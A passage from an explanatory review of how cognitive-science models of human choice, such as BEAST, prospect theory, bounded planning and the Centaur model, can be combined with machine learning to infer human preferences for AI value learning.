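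Cognitive science can also help explain how people interpret each other, which matters whenever a person is deliberately teaching an AI system. In an experiment that Ho and Griffiths describe, people crossed coloured grids in which some colours lost them points. Some simply did the task, while others also had to show an observer which colours were safe. An IRL algorithm estimated the rewards better from the second group. In another experiment, people giving feedback gave a high reward for a fairly good move by a beginner, but a low or even negative one for the same move by an expert who should have known better. It would therefore be a mistake to treat these rewards as a direct measure of how good the move was. Researchers used this finding to design an algorithm that interprets feedback relative to the learner's current behaviour.

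Running resource-rational models backwards, from behaviour to preferences, is less developed. Ho and Griffiths list it as a research opportunity and cite evidence that people already do something similar when they infer preferences from both a decision and how long it took.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, modelled people's choices in a kidney allocation task. Their models process each feature of a case by a learned rule, then combine the results by a fixed rule, such as the two-option form of the Boltzmann formula. The models are interpretable and were at least as accurate as earlier ones, so building in psychology did not reduce accuracy, at least in this task. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) provides a general framework for agents that choose how much effort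 to put into thinking. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, apply resource rationality to the AI system itself, which would use quick heuristics to approximate the agreements that people with different values would reach.

### Incomplete lists and narrow experiments

The main objection to hand-built models is that no list of biases will ever be complete, and that psychologists fitted their theories to narrow laboratory tasks. Lieder and Griffiths accept the first point. They write that researchers have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation.

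Prospect theory illustrates the second part. Tversky and Kahneman estimated its parameters from gambles with two outcomes and stated probabilities, and they acknowledged that no formal theory of framing was available. Outside the laboratory, the theory therefore doesn't specify which reference point a person uses. A $50,000 job offer to someone who earns $45,000 and hoped for $55,000 is a gain relative to their current salary but a loss relative to the salary they hoped for. An AI system using prospect theory would have to guess which reference point applies before it could use the value function.

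The advantage that psychological models have when data is scarce may also disappear as more data is collected. Ho and Griffiths report that these models tended to do best in a 2015 competition that supplied 90 pairs of gambles to learn from. When researchers later collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network predicted people's choices better than every existing psychological theory.

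Defenders of hand-built models can answer that a model built on a general principle does not need a complete list of biases. If biases arise because thinking takes time and effort, a model that accounts for this should predict errors that nobody has catalogued. There is some support for this outside the laboratory. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* uses a large set of real games to argue that players think longer when thinking is worth more, and that they take into account the time it uses up. *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to reading.

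Another answer, from Evans and colleagues, is to keep several models and remain uncertain about which is right. An AI system that considers temptation, ignorance and plain preference as possible explanations for a choice can ask the person or wait, where a system with one fixed model would act. This protects against choosing the wrong bias from those the system considers, but offers much less protection if the person's actual bias isn't among them.

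The reply from resource rationality has its own weakness, because researchers still have to specify how much time and effort thinking takes and which mental steps are available. With enough freedom over these assumptions, they could make almost any behaviour look optimal. This problem is smallest when someone can measure the time or effort independently, as with a chess clock.

Researchers also disagree about which biases are errors. Lieder and Griffiths note that later analyses have challenged many supposed errors, including the gambler's fallacy and confirmation bias. In some cases, participants had different goals from the ones the experimenter intended, or used strategies that work well in ordinary life and fail only in the laboratory. An AI system that corrected for such a "bias" would override what the person wanted.

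## The case for combining learned models with built-in structure

A theory of choice can be broadly right but wrong about the details. Prospect theory correctly implies that most people will refuse an even bet to win or lose $100, but it is much less accurate about how many people will accept a more complicated bet. A neural network can learn such details, but it needs many examples, a lot of them just to learn what psychologists already know. The third view is that researchers should build in what theory gets right and let a network learn the rest.

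In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) argue that machine learning had done little to improve predictions of human choices mainly because data were scarce. Human behaviour is noisy, and psychologists typically develop their theories from at most a few hundred data points. A theory's predictions are closer to human behaviour than an untrained network's, so they give the network a better starting point.

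Value learning is another reason to build in structure, because researchers can give a model a separate part for what a person wants and let the model learn other parts. But most work on combined models has aimed at better predictions, and researchers have tested few of the methods on how well they recover what people want.

### Theory in the training data

Bourgin and colleagues put the theory into the data that a network learns from. They used BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a theory of how people choose between gambles. In BEAST, a person prefers gamble A to gamble B when

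(estimate of A − estimate of B) + (samples for A − samples for B) + noise > 0

The estimates are the person's best guesses at each gamble's average payoff. The samples are outcomes the person imagines, and four tendencies can distort them: assuming the worst, treating all outcomes as equally likely, noticing only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and avoiding the gamble more likely to bring immediate regret. An even bet to win or lose $100 has the same average payoff as a certain $0. Three of the tendencies leave the two options tied, but a person who assumes the worst imagines losing $100, so the sum favours refusing the bet.

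The method has three steps:

1. Generate about 100,000 new pairs of gambles and calculate what BEAST predicts people would choose.
2. Train a network to reproduce those predictions.
3. Continue training on a small set of real human choices, with a learning rate a thousand times lower, so that the network keeps most of what it learned from BEAST.

Bourgin and colleagues tested the result on the 2015 competition in which psychological models had done best. Each model predicted the share of people who would choose a given gamble. The last column below is the square root of the mean squared error, which roughly measures how far off a model usually was.

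| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the human data alone | 0.0739 | 27 percentage points |
| BEAST alone | 0.0099 | 10 points |
| Best earlier combination of BEAST and machine learning | 0.0070 | 8 points |
| Network trained on BEAST, then on human data | 0.0053 | 7 points |

On data from a similar competition in 2018, Bourgin and colleagues' method had an error of 0.0048, against 0.0057 for the winning entry. The comparison is slightly unfair to the winning entry, because they built their method after the answers had been published. They warn that researchers often end up tuning their models to a published test set, and that these test sets were small.

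Later researchers have tried the same idea with language models. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes training models first on 20,000 choices labelled by BEAST and then on choices between lotteries described in words.

All of this concerns predicting choices. BEAST keeps the average payoff separate from the four distorting tendencies, so a system could in principle remove the distortions and predict what the person would choose without them. The trained network takes in the numbers that describe two gambles and returns a percentage, and its thousands of weights aren't divided into labelled parts for payoff and bias. Bourgin and colleagues accept that they gave up some interpretability for accuracy, but for value learning, the separation of payoff from bias was the most useful part of the theory.

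### Theory as an input

Researchers can also use a theory's predictions as one input to a machine-learning system. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the insights a theory can provide, which are single tendencies such as loss aversion, from foresights, which are numerical predictions from a complete model that combines several tendencies.

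An older study gave some reason to expect foresights to be useless. Expert pathologists looked at biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, listed the features they considered important and predicted how long each patient would survive. A statistical formula that combined the features did far better than the pathologists' predictions, and adding those predictions to the formula didn't always improve it. By analogy, a researcher who knows which tendencies matter might do best to list them and let a computer combine them.

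In the 2018 competition, by contrast, the winning entry combined machine learning with the psychological model BEAST. The organisers released human choices on 210 pairs of gambles and asked for predictions on 60 new ones. The winner used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Its 38 inputs included the description of the gambles, features drawn from the mechanisms in BEAST, and BEAST's own predictions. When Plonsky and colleagues removed either these features or BEAST's predictions, the model became less accurate.

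Each model's score is the number of people researchers would have to observe before those people's average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored 23.7. The best entry that used no machine learning scored 22.7, which was not significantly different from the winner statistically. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th out of 20. Theory therefore accounted for most of the accuracy with this little data.

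Plonsky and colleagues also tried other theories on choices made without feedback. They scored each theory alone, then used its predictions as an input to a random forest, another method based on decision trees:

| Theory | Score alone | Score as an input |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.24 | 16.75 |
| Prospect theory with random noise | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 0.97 | 6.13 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.57 | 3.72 |

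The priority heuristic is a rule for comparing gambles one feature at a time. Machine learning improved every theory, and the worst ones most, but it did not make a poor theory as useful as a good one.

According to a footnote in their paper, a method based on decision trees would do equally well if every prediction from BEAST were reversed, so that 80% became 20%, because the trees use the predictions only to tell one kind of case from another. A theory can therefore be a very useful input even if it predicts the opposite of what people prefer when choosing between gambles. This matters more for value learning than the scores do, because it means that high accuracy in the combined model is not evidence that the theory inside it correctly describes what people want.

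In the published version of the paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that the winning model, later named BEAST-GB, predicted choices in two large datasets more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also generalised to experimental settings it had not been trained on. These results suggest that theory can help even when data are plentiful. However, none of the tests measured whether the model could recover a reward function.

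### Sound planning with false beliefs

For recovering rewards, it is more useful to put the structure inside the planner. In the standard model of planning, the value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is how much future rewards count, P gives the chance of each possible next state s′, and V is the value of that state. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, treat each of several biases as a change to one part of this equation. For example, a short-sighted person uses too small a γ, and a person who misunderstands how the world works uses the wrong P.

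Reddy and colleagues (2018) built on the second idea. Their method assumes that a person plans soundly but may have false beliefs about what their actions will do, and it infers those beliefs from the person's behaviour.

Suppose a woman can walk to work over an icy bridge or take a longer route. Crossing the bridge would save her 10 minutes, but slipping would be as bad for her as losing 50 minutes. The real chance of slipping is 5%, but she believes it is 30%. She therefore calculates an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 = 15 minutes, which is more than the 10 she would save, so she takes the longer route. If she knew the real chance, she would calculate an expected loss of 2.5 minutes and cross.

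An AI system that assumes she knows the real chance will conclude that avoiding a slip is worth more than 10 / 0.05 = 200 minutes to her. It might then send her on a 30-minute detour to avoid a real 20% chance of slipping, although by her own values avoiding that risk is worth only 10 minutes.

The long walk alone reveals only the product of her belief and her dislike of slipping. Suppose the system also observes her on another icy path, where how bad a slip would be for her is already known, and finds that she takes a detour whenever it is less than 30% as bad as a slip. It can infer that she believes the chance of slipping is 30%. Applied to the bridge, this belief implies that she considers a slip as bad as losing more than 10 / 0.3 ≈ 33 minutes, which is consistent with the true figure of 50. The inference is valid only if she believes the chance of slipping is the same in both places.

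Hong and colleagues report that Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards more accurately by explicitly learning people's beliefs about how the world works. This tested how well the method recovers rewards, not only how well it predicts choices.

False beliefs are also among the easiest errors to justify correcting. The chance of slipping is a matter of fact, and someone would probably be glad to learn that it was 5%. The method still needs the normative assumption that people want what they would choose if they had the facts right, but few would reject it in a case like this.

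The method's weakness is that it can explain a departure from good planning only by the kind of error it models. If the woman takes the long way because she enjoys walking by the river, and the system has not considered that as a possible reward, it may attribute the detour to an exaggerated fear of ice. If she takes it out of habit, the system cannot represent the real explanation.

### How far ahead people think

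People can also plan badly because they stop thinking too soon. Latent inference budget models, which Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2023, treat the amount of computation a person does as an unknown and infer it from behaviour. If k is the number of steps a person looks ahead, the probability of an action is an average over the possible values of k:

P(action | reward) = Σ P(k) · P(action | reward, k)

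The researchers specify how someone with a given budget would plan, and the model learns how large people's budgets are.

Suppose, for example, that a chess player can take a pawn but will lose their queen three moves later by doing so. A player who looks one move ahead takes the pawn 90% of the time, and one who looks five moves ahead takes it 5% of the time. If a system initially gives both kinds of player equal probability, then observes the player take the pawn in two such positions, the odds become 0.81 to 0.0025, or 324 to 1, that the player looks only one move ahead. The system can therefore explain the lost queens by short-sighted planning, without inferring that the player wanted to lose them.

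Boltzmann rationality could explain the same mistakes with a low β, but a low β also implies that the player will often leave the queen where the opponent can take it on the next move. Someone who looks only one move ahead would avoid that. Easy decisions therefore help show whether a person is careless in general or only fails to look far enough ahead.

Jacob and colleagues tested their models on predicting moves in human chess games and inferring goals from routes. The second test is closer to value learning, though a destination is much simpler to infer than a person's values.

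This approach resembles resource rationality, but it doesn't assume that people choose the best amount of thinking. A tired player may stop too early even by their own standards, and a model that learns the search budget k can allow for that. The researchers still choose the form of the search, though, so if a player goes wrong by ignoring a whole type of move, no value of k will describe the mistake correctly.

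### A prior over whole policies

The methods for false beliefs and limited thinking each name a source of error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, by Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), assumes less. In ordinary Boltzmann rationality, a person makes a fresh random error at every choice. Laidlaw and Dragan suppose instead that each person has a policy and sticks to it, and that better policies are more common:

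P(policy) ∝ exp(β · expected total reward of the policy)

This lets a system expect people to be roughly competent and still learn any consistent habits a person has by watching them.

A cook who can walk round a counter to the left or the right shows the difference. Suppose left is slightly quicker and, across many cooks, 30% of walks go right. Under ordinary Boltzmann rationality, the chance that this cook goes right next time is 30%, even if they have gone right on the last five occasions. Now suppose that most cooks have a habit, so that some nearly always go left and fewer nearly always go right. With one simple distribution of that kind, the same five walks raise the prediction to 88%. (The distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.7, which has a mean of 30% and puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%.)

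Laidlaw and Dragan tested their method on predicting people's behaviour and cooperating with them in the game Overcooked. The method did about as well as models trained to imitate people, and it used far less data. The reward was already known, so the test did not involve inferring it from behaviour.

The same prior could still help with the problem Boltzmann models have with repeated mistakes. Suppose a system does not know whether a cook wants to take the quicker route or prefers going right. On average, cooks who prefer going right do so 70% of the time, and cooks who want the quicker route go right 30% of the time. The system observes ten walks, all to the right. If errors are independent from one walk to the next, the evidence favours a preference for the right by (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. If cooks have habits like those just described, the evidence favours that preference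 by only about 6 to 1, because the ten walks may be repetitions of one habit rather than ten separate decisions.

A system that allows for habits would therefore be slower to mistake a habit for a preference. It would also be slower to recognise a real preference, because someone who always does what they want behaves as consistently as someone acting from habit. The prior makes the system more uncertain, which is probably an improvement, but it is not enough to distinguish habits from preferences.

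### Using a learned model to repair a theory

Another way to combine theory and learning is to use a network to find what a theory has missed, but leave the network out of the final model. Agrawal and colleagues proposed this in 2020 and called it scientific regret minimisation. As Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, researchers compare a theory with a flexible network and look for responses that only the network predicts well.

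Looking at all of a theory's errors would be less useful, because many of them are noise that no theory should be expected to explain, such as someone pressing the wrong key. But if a network can predict a response, there is probably a pattern behind it that a better theory could capture.

The method normally needs a large dataset from the experiment being studied to train the network. Binz and colleagues instead used their general model, Centaur, so they could apply the method to a study with fewer than 100 participants.

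In that study, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. The experts differed in reliability. Binz and colleagues first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model designed for step-by-step reasoning, to explain the choices. One explanation it generated was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

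The researchers turned this into a formal model. It fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, scoring 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better and extra parameters are penalised. Centaur did much better, scoring 72.5. In all the choices that Centaur predicted and the new rule missed, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert had recommended it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict two-step rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and following the best expert. This improved the score to 71.7, as good as Centaur's, and the model was still simple enough to read.

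A readable model lets researchers ask whether a choice was a mistake. In one case, the expert who was 90% reliable liked only product A, those who were 80% and 70% reliable liked only product B, and the one who was 60% reliable liked both. The participant chose A, although more experts liked B.

Suppose an expert's reliability is the chance that they are right about which product is better, and that the experts err independently. The probability of the experts giving these opinions is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if B is better. A has a 49% chance of being the better product, so the participant who chose it was almost as likely to be right as if they had chosen B. If researchers know how much weight people give to the best expert, they can compare it with the weight that the expert's reliability justifies.

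The case study is encouraging but small. Binz and colleagues scored the revised model on the same experiment they had used to revise it. The Akaike criterion penalises extra parameters but does not correct for choosing the new rule after seeing the errors, so a new experiment would be a better test.

Castro and colleagues (2025) automated more of the search for theories by having a language model write candidate theories of behaviour as short programs, then keeping and varying the ones that predicted best. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* describes a network modified to produce an interpretable model of how people play strategic games. The model indicates that people's ability to respond well, and to reason about what others will do, depends heavily on how complex the game is. A hand-built model that gave each person one fixed level of skill would not capture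 this dependence.

These methods partly answer the objection that nobody can list every bias, since researchers can use a network to find patterns they had not thought of. But revising a theory so that it predicts a consistent mistake doesn't identify the behaviour as a mistake.

### When the built-in structure is wrong

A critic can say that combined models have the same fault as hand-built ones. If the built-in structure is wrong, it will mislead the system, and the learned parts may hide the problem by making the predictions look good.

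Supporters can reply that data can override built-in structure. Suppose a theory predicts that 80% of people will choose gamble A, when the true share is 60%. A system could treat the theory as equivalent to observing 20 people, 16 of whom chose A. After it observes 10 real people, 6 of whom choose A, its estimate is (16 + 6) / 30, or 73%. After it observes 1,000 people choosing A at the same rate, its estimate is about 60.4%, and the theory has almost no influence. Shah and colleagues used a related soft assumption when they started a learned planner close to optimal planning and then let training change it.

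Bourgin and colleagues got results that fit this account. They trained networks on different amounts of data from a new collection of human choices on 13,000 pairs of gambles. With 1% of the training data, the network that started from BEAST had an error of 0.016, against 0.039 for a network that started from scratch. With all of the data, the errors were almost the same, at 0.00945 and 0.00947. This shows that a good theory does no harm when data are plentiful. It is weaker evidence that more data would correct a network that started from a bad theory, since BEAST was already one of the best available.

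Networks with different starting points can be equally accurate on one dataset and still differ on another. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) trained similar networks on the large dataset of online workers and tested them on the 2015 competition, which used laboratory participants. On the competition's test problems, the network that started from BEAST had an error of 0.0138, compared with 0.0194 for the other network. BEAST was developed to describe behaviour in laboratory experiments like these, which gave its network an advantage, but training on the large online dataset did not erase that advantage.

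Training on data can also override useful built-in structure. Thomas and colleagues took a network that had started from BEAST, trained it further on the laboratory choices and tested it on the online ones. Its error was 0.0277, slightly worse than the 0.0253 for BEAST without any further training, because it had learned details of the first group's behaviour that did not carry over to the second.

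The reply about soft assumptions has a more basic limit in value learning, because data can correct an assumption only if the assumption affects the system's predictions. In the canteen example, the diner's choices determine only the sum of the value gap and the pull towards cake, which is 1.39. Suppose a system starts with equally uncertain estimates of 0 for the value gap and 2 for the pull. It predicts a sum of 2, so observing 1.39 lowers both estimates by about 0.3, implying that the diner slightly prefers salad. Another system that starts with both estimates at 0 raises each by about 0.7, implying that the diner prefers cake.

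Data can override the assumptions in both systems, but both end up predicting the diner's choices perfectly, so observing more lunches would not reduce the difference between them.

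## Which models predict people better, and in which situations

Learned models now predict people's choices better than hand-built models in most large comparisons. Their advantage is clearest in situations that resemble their training data, and researchers disagree about how far it extends to other situations.

### Scoring a prediction

The usual score is the negative log-likelihood. For each choice, a researcher takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did, and drops the minus sign. The score is the average over all the choices, and lower is better.

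The canteen diner, who picks cake at 80% of lunches, shows how this works:

| Model's probability of cake | Score on a cake day | Score on a salad day | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |

The last two models both predict cake every day, so they are right equally often. But the third gives salad almost no probability, so it scores very badly on days when the person picks salad, and its overall score is worse than a coin toss.

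No model can average below 0.50 here unless something else, such as the weather or yesterday's lunch, helps predict when the person will have salad. Psychologists call this limit the noise ceiling.

### Thirteen thousand pairs of gambles

Researchers have proposed more theories of how people choose between gambles than of almost any other kind of choice, and *To each their own theory* cites a count of at least 65. For a long time, they had too little data to decide between these theories. That changed when Bourgin and colleagues collected more than 240,000 judgments in a dataset now known as choices13k.

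Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used this dataset to search for better theories. Most theories of risky choice fix the shape of a curve in advance, as Tversky and Kahneman did when they raised each gain to the power of 0.88. Peterson and his colleagues kept the structure of a theory and let a neural network learn the curve. In the version they call neural expected utility, the probability of choosing gamble A is

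P(A) ∝ exp(η · Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is a possible outcome, pᵢ is its probability and u is the learned curve. The parameter η measures how consistently people choose the better gamble, as β does in Boltzmann rationality.

Suppose the network learns that $0 is worth 0, $40 is worth 0.5 and $100 is worth 0.8. A 50% chance of $100 is then worth 0.4, less than a sure $40. With η = 5, the model predicts that 38% of people will take the gamble.

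Because the network can learn almost any curve, its score indicates how well the best possible theory of this type could predict. If the network still predicts badly, the problem is the theory's structure, not the choice of formula. The most flexible alternative is an unconstrained network, which has no such structure.

Which kind of model predicts better depends on how much data there is. A theory with a fixed formula has only a few numbers to learn, so it needs little data to get as good as it can. An unconstrained network starts far behind but keeps improving as data is added. Psychological models did best with the 90 pairs of gambles in the 2015 competition, but with the full choices13k dataset the unconstrained network beat every existing theory, as Ho and Griffiths report.

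*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that the learned curve had the same S shape as the one in prospect theory, although nobody had built it in. The networks also captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. In particular, the value people gave to an outcome depended on its context in ways no theory had described. Peterson and his colleagues' new model keeps the insights of earlier theories and predicts better than they do.

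This context-dependence complicates value learning because a reward function is supposed to give each outcome one number. If someone values $40 more when it is offered alongside one gamble than another, predicting that shift accurately doesn't establish whether their values change with the alternatives or the shift is a bias.

Large datasets have favoured networks in other tasks too. Oh and Gobet describe networks that Kuperwajs and colleagues trained on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the board game 4-in-a-row. Researchers used the networks to find systematic failures in a hand-built model of how players search ahead. They could not have found these failures in the raw data alone. However, Plonsky and colleagues showed with BEAST-GB that plentiful data do not guarantee that a network predicts better.

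### One model for 160 experiments

A network trained only on gambles can predict only choices between gambles, but Binz and colleagues designed Centaur to predict people's choices in any experiment that can be described in words. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and turned 160 psychological experiments into written transcripts. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw and which keys they pressed.

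The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Binz and colleagues left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total. They trained these to predict the participants' responses and nothing else in the transcripts.

They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. The competitors were Llama without the extra training and a collection of hand-built cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment. Three further tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101:

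| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three-armed bandit | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On familiar experiments, Centaur's score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. The margin is modest, but Centaur predicted better in all but one experiment.

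The test with a new cover story used the two-step task. In the usual version, a participant chooses one of two spaceships, lands on a planet and asks one of two aliens for treasure. The chance of finding treasure drifts over time, so the participant has to keep learning. Psych-101 includes this spaceship version. For the test, Binz and colleagues used a version with magic carpets, which is not in Psych-101.

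In a bandit task, people choose repeatedly between slot machines whose payoffs they don't know. Psych-101 includes bandit tasks with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Guessing at random among three machines would score 1.10, so the cognitive model's score of 0.98 means that very little of what it had learned elsewhere carried over.

For the last test, Binz and colleagues deliberately left all logical reasoning out of the training data. They gave no score for a cognitive model because it was unclear how to build one that could learn anything relevant from the other experiments. Centaur has an advantage here because a hand-built model usually can't predict anything outside the task it was designed for.

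Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play through some experiments using its own earlier choices as the history. This is a harder test than predicting the next key press, because models that predict single choices well can drift away from human behaviour over a long run of their own choices. In a game with two slot machines, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people.

The comparison may have been slightly unfair to the cognitive models. Centaur reads everything a participant has done so far, so its predictions can adapt to how careful or erratic that person is. The hand-built model of the two-step task also tracks past choices and rewards, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses the same five parameter values for everyone. Estimating each person's learning rate separately might have improved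 its predictions.

The cognitive model was also at a disadvantage in the magic-carpet test because its parameters came from people who had played with spaceships, but this mattered less. When Da Pelo and colleagues re-estimated the parameters on some participants from the magic-carpet study and tested the model on others, its score improved from 0.61 to 0.59, still well behind Centaur's 0.51.

### Whether Centaur uses the task

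Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from patterns in people's successive choices. For example, someone who has pressed J six times in a row may well press J again, whatever the experiment is about. They found that Centaur could beat cognitive models even with no description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models when they removed the history of choices.

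Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one, for example, people learn which trees grow well in which garden. Liu and Ding tried three changes:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
- They replaced the instructions with a false rule, which told the model always to answer J.
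- They removed everything except the participant's choices.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions or with the false rule, and on two tasks with only the choices left. It did worse after every change than with the original transcripts, so it was using some of the missing information. Liu and Ding nevertheless conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

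The false rule is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The rest of the transcript still showed participants pressing keys other than J. A human reader asked to predict the next key would conclude that the participant wasn't following the rule, and would ignore it too.

The result from the choices alone is harder to dismiss, because Centaur was given only the choices, as a list of letters, and still beat cognitive models that had the full details of the task. But those models apparently missed some simple pattern in the order of people's choices, which researchers could add by hand. The model of the two-step task, for example, already has a term for repeating the previous choice.

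Four tasks are a small sample, and Liu and Ding chose the ones that suited Centaur best. Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on 27 experiments. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained when they removed information. Suppose guessing between two keys scores 0.69, where lower is better, and a model scores 0.44 with the full transcript and 0.48 without the instructions. Its advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.21, so 84% of it remains.

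That was also the average in their experiments:

| What the models could read | Share of the advantage that survived |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Same layout, with details replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −12% |
| Choices and a minimal instruction | −26% |

The negative figures mean the models did worse than guessing. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models depend mainly on what participants saw and what feedback they received. The instructions matter much less, as Liu and Ding had found. Xie and Zhu's result for choices alone holds for the two tasks of this kind that they examined, but not on average.

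Part of the drop may have occurred because the models had never seen transcripts full of placeholders, and unfamiliar text can lead a language model to make confident errors. A model that only lacked information should do about as well as guessing, not worse. The test is still good evidence that the order of key presses doesn't explain most of the accuracy, at least for these smaller relatives of Centaur.

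Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments, and the models' sensitivity to order matched each experiment's design. In one, people picked the odd one out of three objects. These trials were independent of each other, and shuffling them hardly changed the models' predictions. In the other, each offer of money now or later depended on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling changed the predictions.

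### Prediction without a theory

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) accept Centaur's accuracy but argue in *Not Even Wrong* that the model contains no account of how people think. They believe it could have learned to predict people who remember long lists better than short ones, although no serious theory of memory allows for such people. If a model could fit almost any behaviour, we learn little about why people act as they do from its success in predicting human behaviour.

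This is partly a dispute about what psychology is for, and it might not affect an AI system that only needs predictions. It matters more when the system has to predict behaviour in new situations. A theory that rules out some kinds of behaviour gives a reason to expect that people won't behave that way in untested situations either, whereas the only reason to trust a learned model there is its past accuracy.

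Orr and colleagues also point out that the competition left out important rivals built on established cognitive architectures, such as ACT-R and Soar, which simulate memory and decision-making with a fixed set of mechanisms. So Centaur has beaten many hand-built models, but the competition didn't test it against this type.

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that models could do about as well as Centaur without any training on human choices. They let five ordinary language models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, look up information about rewards in the two-step task. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, slightly worse than Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better).

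A control experiment by Da Pelo and colleagues weakens this result. When they removed the reward information for the current trial, the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the level of a coin toss. The models had therefore depended on information about the trial they were predicting. Da Pelo and colleagues also describe their comparison with Centaur as approximate. They estimated the probabilities from repeated answers, while Binz and colleagues read them directly from the model.

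### When the people or the setting change

Thomas and colleagues found that their networks did worse when trained on online participants and tested on laboratory participants, or the reverse, and they traced part of the problem to noise. When one gamble in a pair was clearly better, the online participants' choices were closer to an even split than they should have been. When Thomas and colleagues added noise to the predictions of a network trained on laboratory choices, it predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not trained on them.

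This kind of dataset bias could mislead an AI system about what people value. Suppose 90% of attentive people choose the better of two gambles, but a fifth of online participants press keys at random. The share choosing the better gamble falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the inferred value gap between the gambles falls from ln 9 ≈ 2.20 to about 1.52. A system that learned from these participants would underestimate how much people care about the difference by nearly a third, even though it would predict the choices of similar participants very well.

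*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared economic models with flexible machine-learning methods at predicting the guaranteed amount that people value as much as a gamble. The machine-learning methods did better when the training and test data came from the same source, but the economic models did better when the sources differed.

Centaur's success with magic carpets and the three-armed bandit seems to point the other way. The most likely explanation is that it was trained on a much wider range of material. A method trained on one set of gambles cannot distinguish general patterns from those specific to those gambles and those people. Centaur was trained on 160 experiments, and its base model, Llama, had already been trained on a vast amount of text.

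Even so, learned models do much worse on unfamiliar experiments. Oh and Gobet compared eight of their models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On Psych-101, all the scores fell between 0.509 and 0.537 (lower is better), so size hardly mattered. With enough adjustable parameters in the added training, even the smallest model matched their reproduction of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times as large. On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, the scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models were clearly better.

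Training on human choices also helped less outside Psych-101. All fourteen models that Oh and Gobet trained on millions of human choices beat the best model without this training on familiar experiments. On new experiments, only three beat the best model without it, which had 14 billion parameters.

Centaur itself has done better. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested it on new tasks from Psych-201, which is about 3.5 times the size of Psych-101. Its training on human choices improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This supports the claim that Centaur generalises, but it doesn't answer Xie and Zhu's objection, because people may also repeat their earlier choices in new experiments.

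The same study compared language models before and after they were trained to be assistants. The versions trained only to predict text consistently predicted people better. In the Qwen family, the gap caused by training to follow instructions grew from 0.02 standard deviations in one generation to 0.16 in a later one. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason correctly may overwrite the human biases it had picked up from text. An AI assistant may therefore be a poor model of human behaviour, even if the text-predicting model it was built from is a good one.

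### Successors to Centaur

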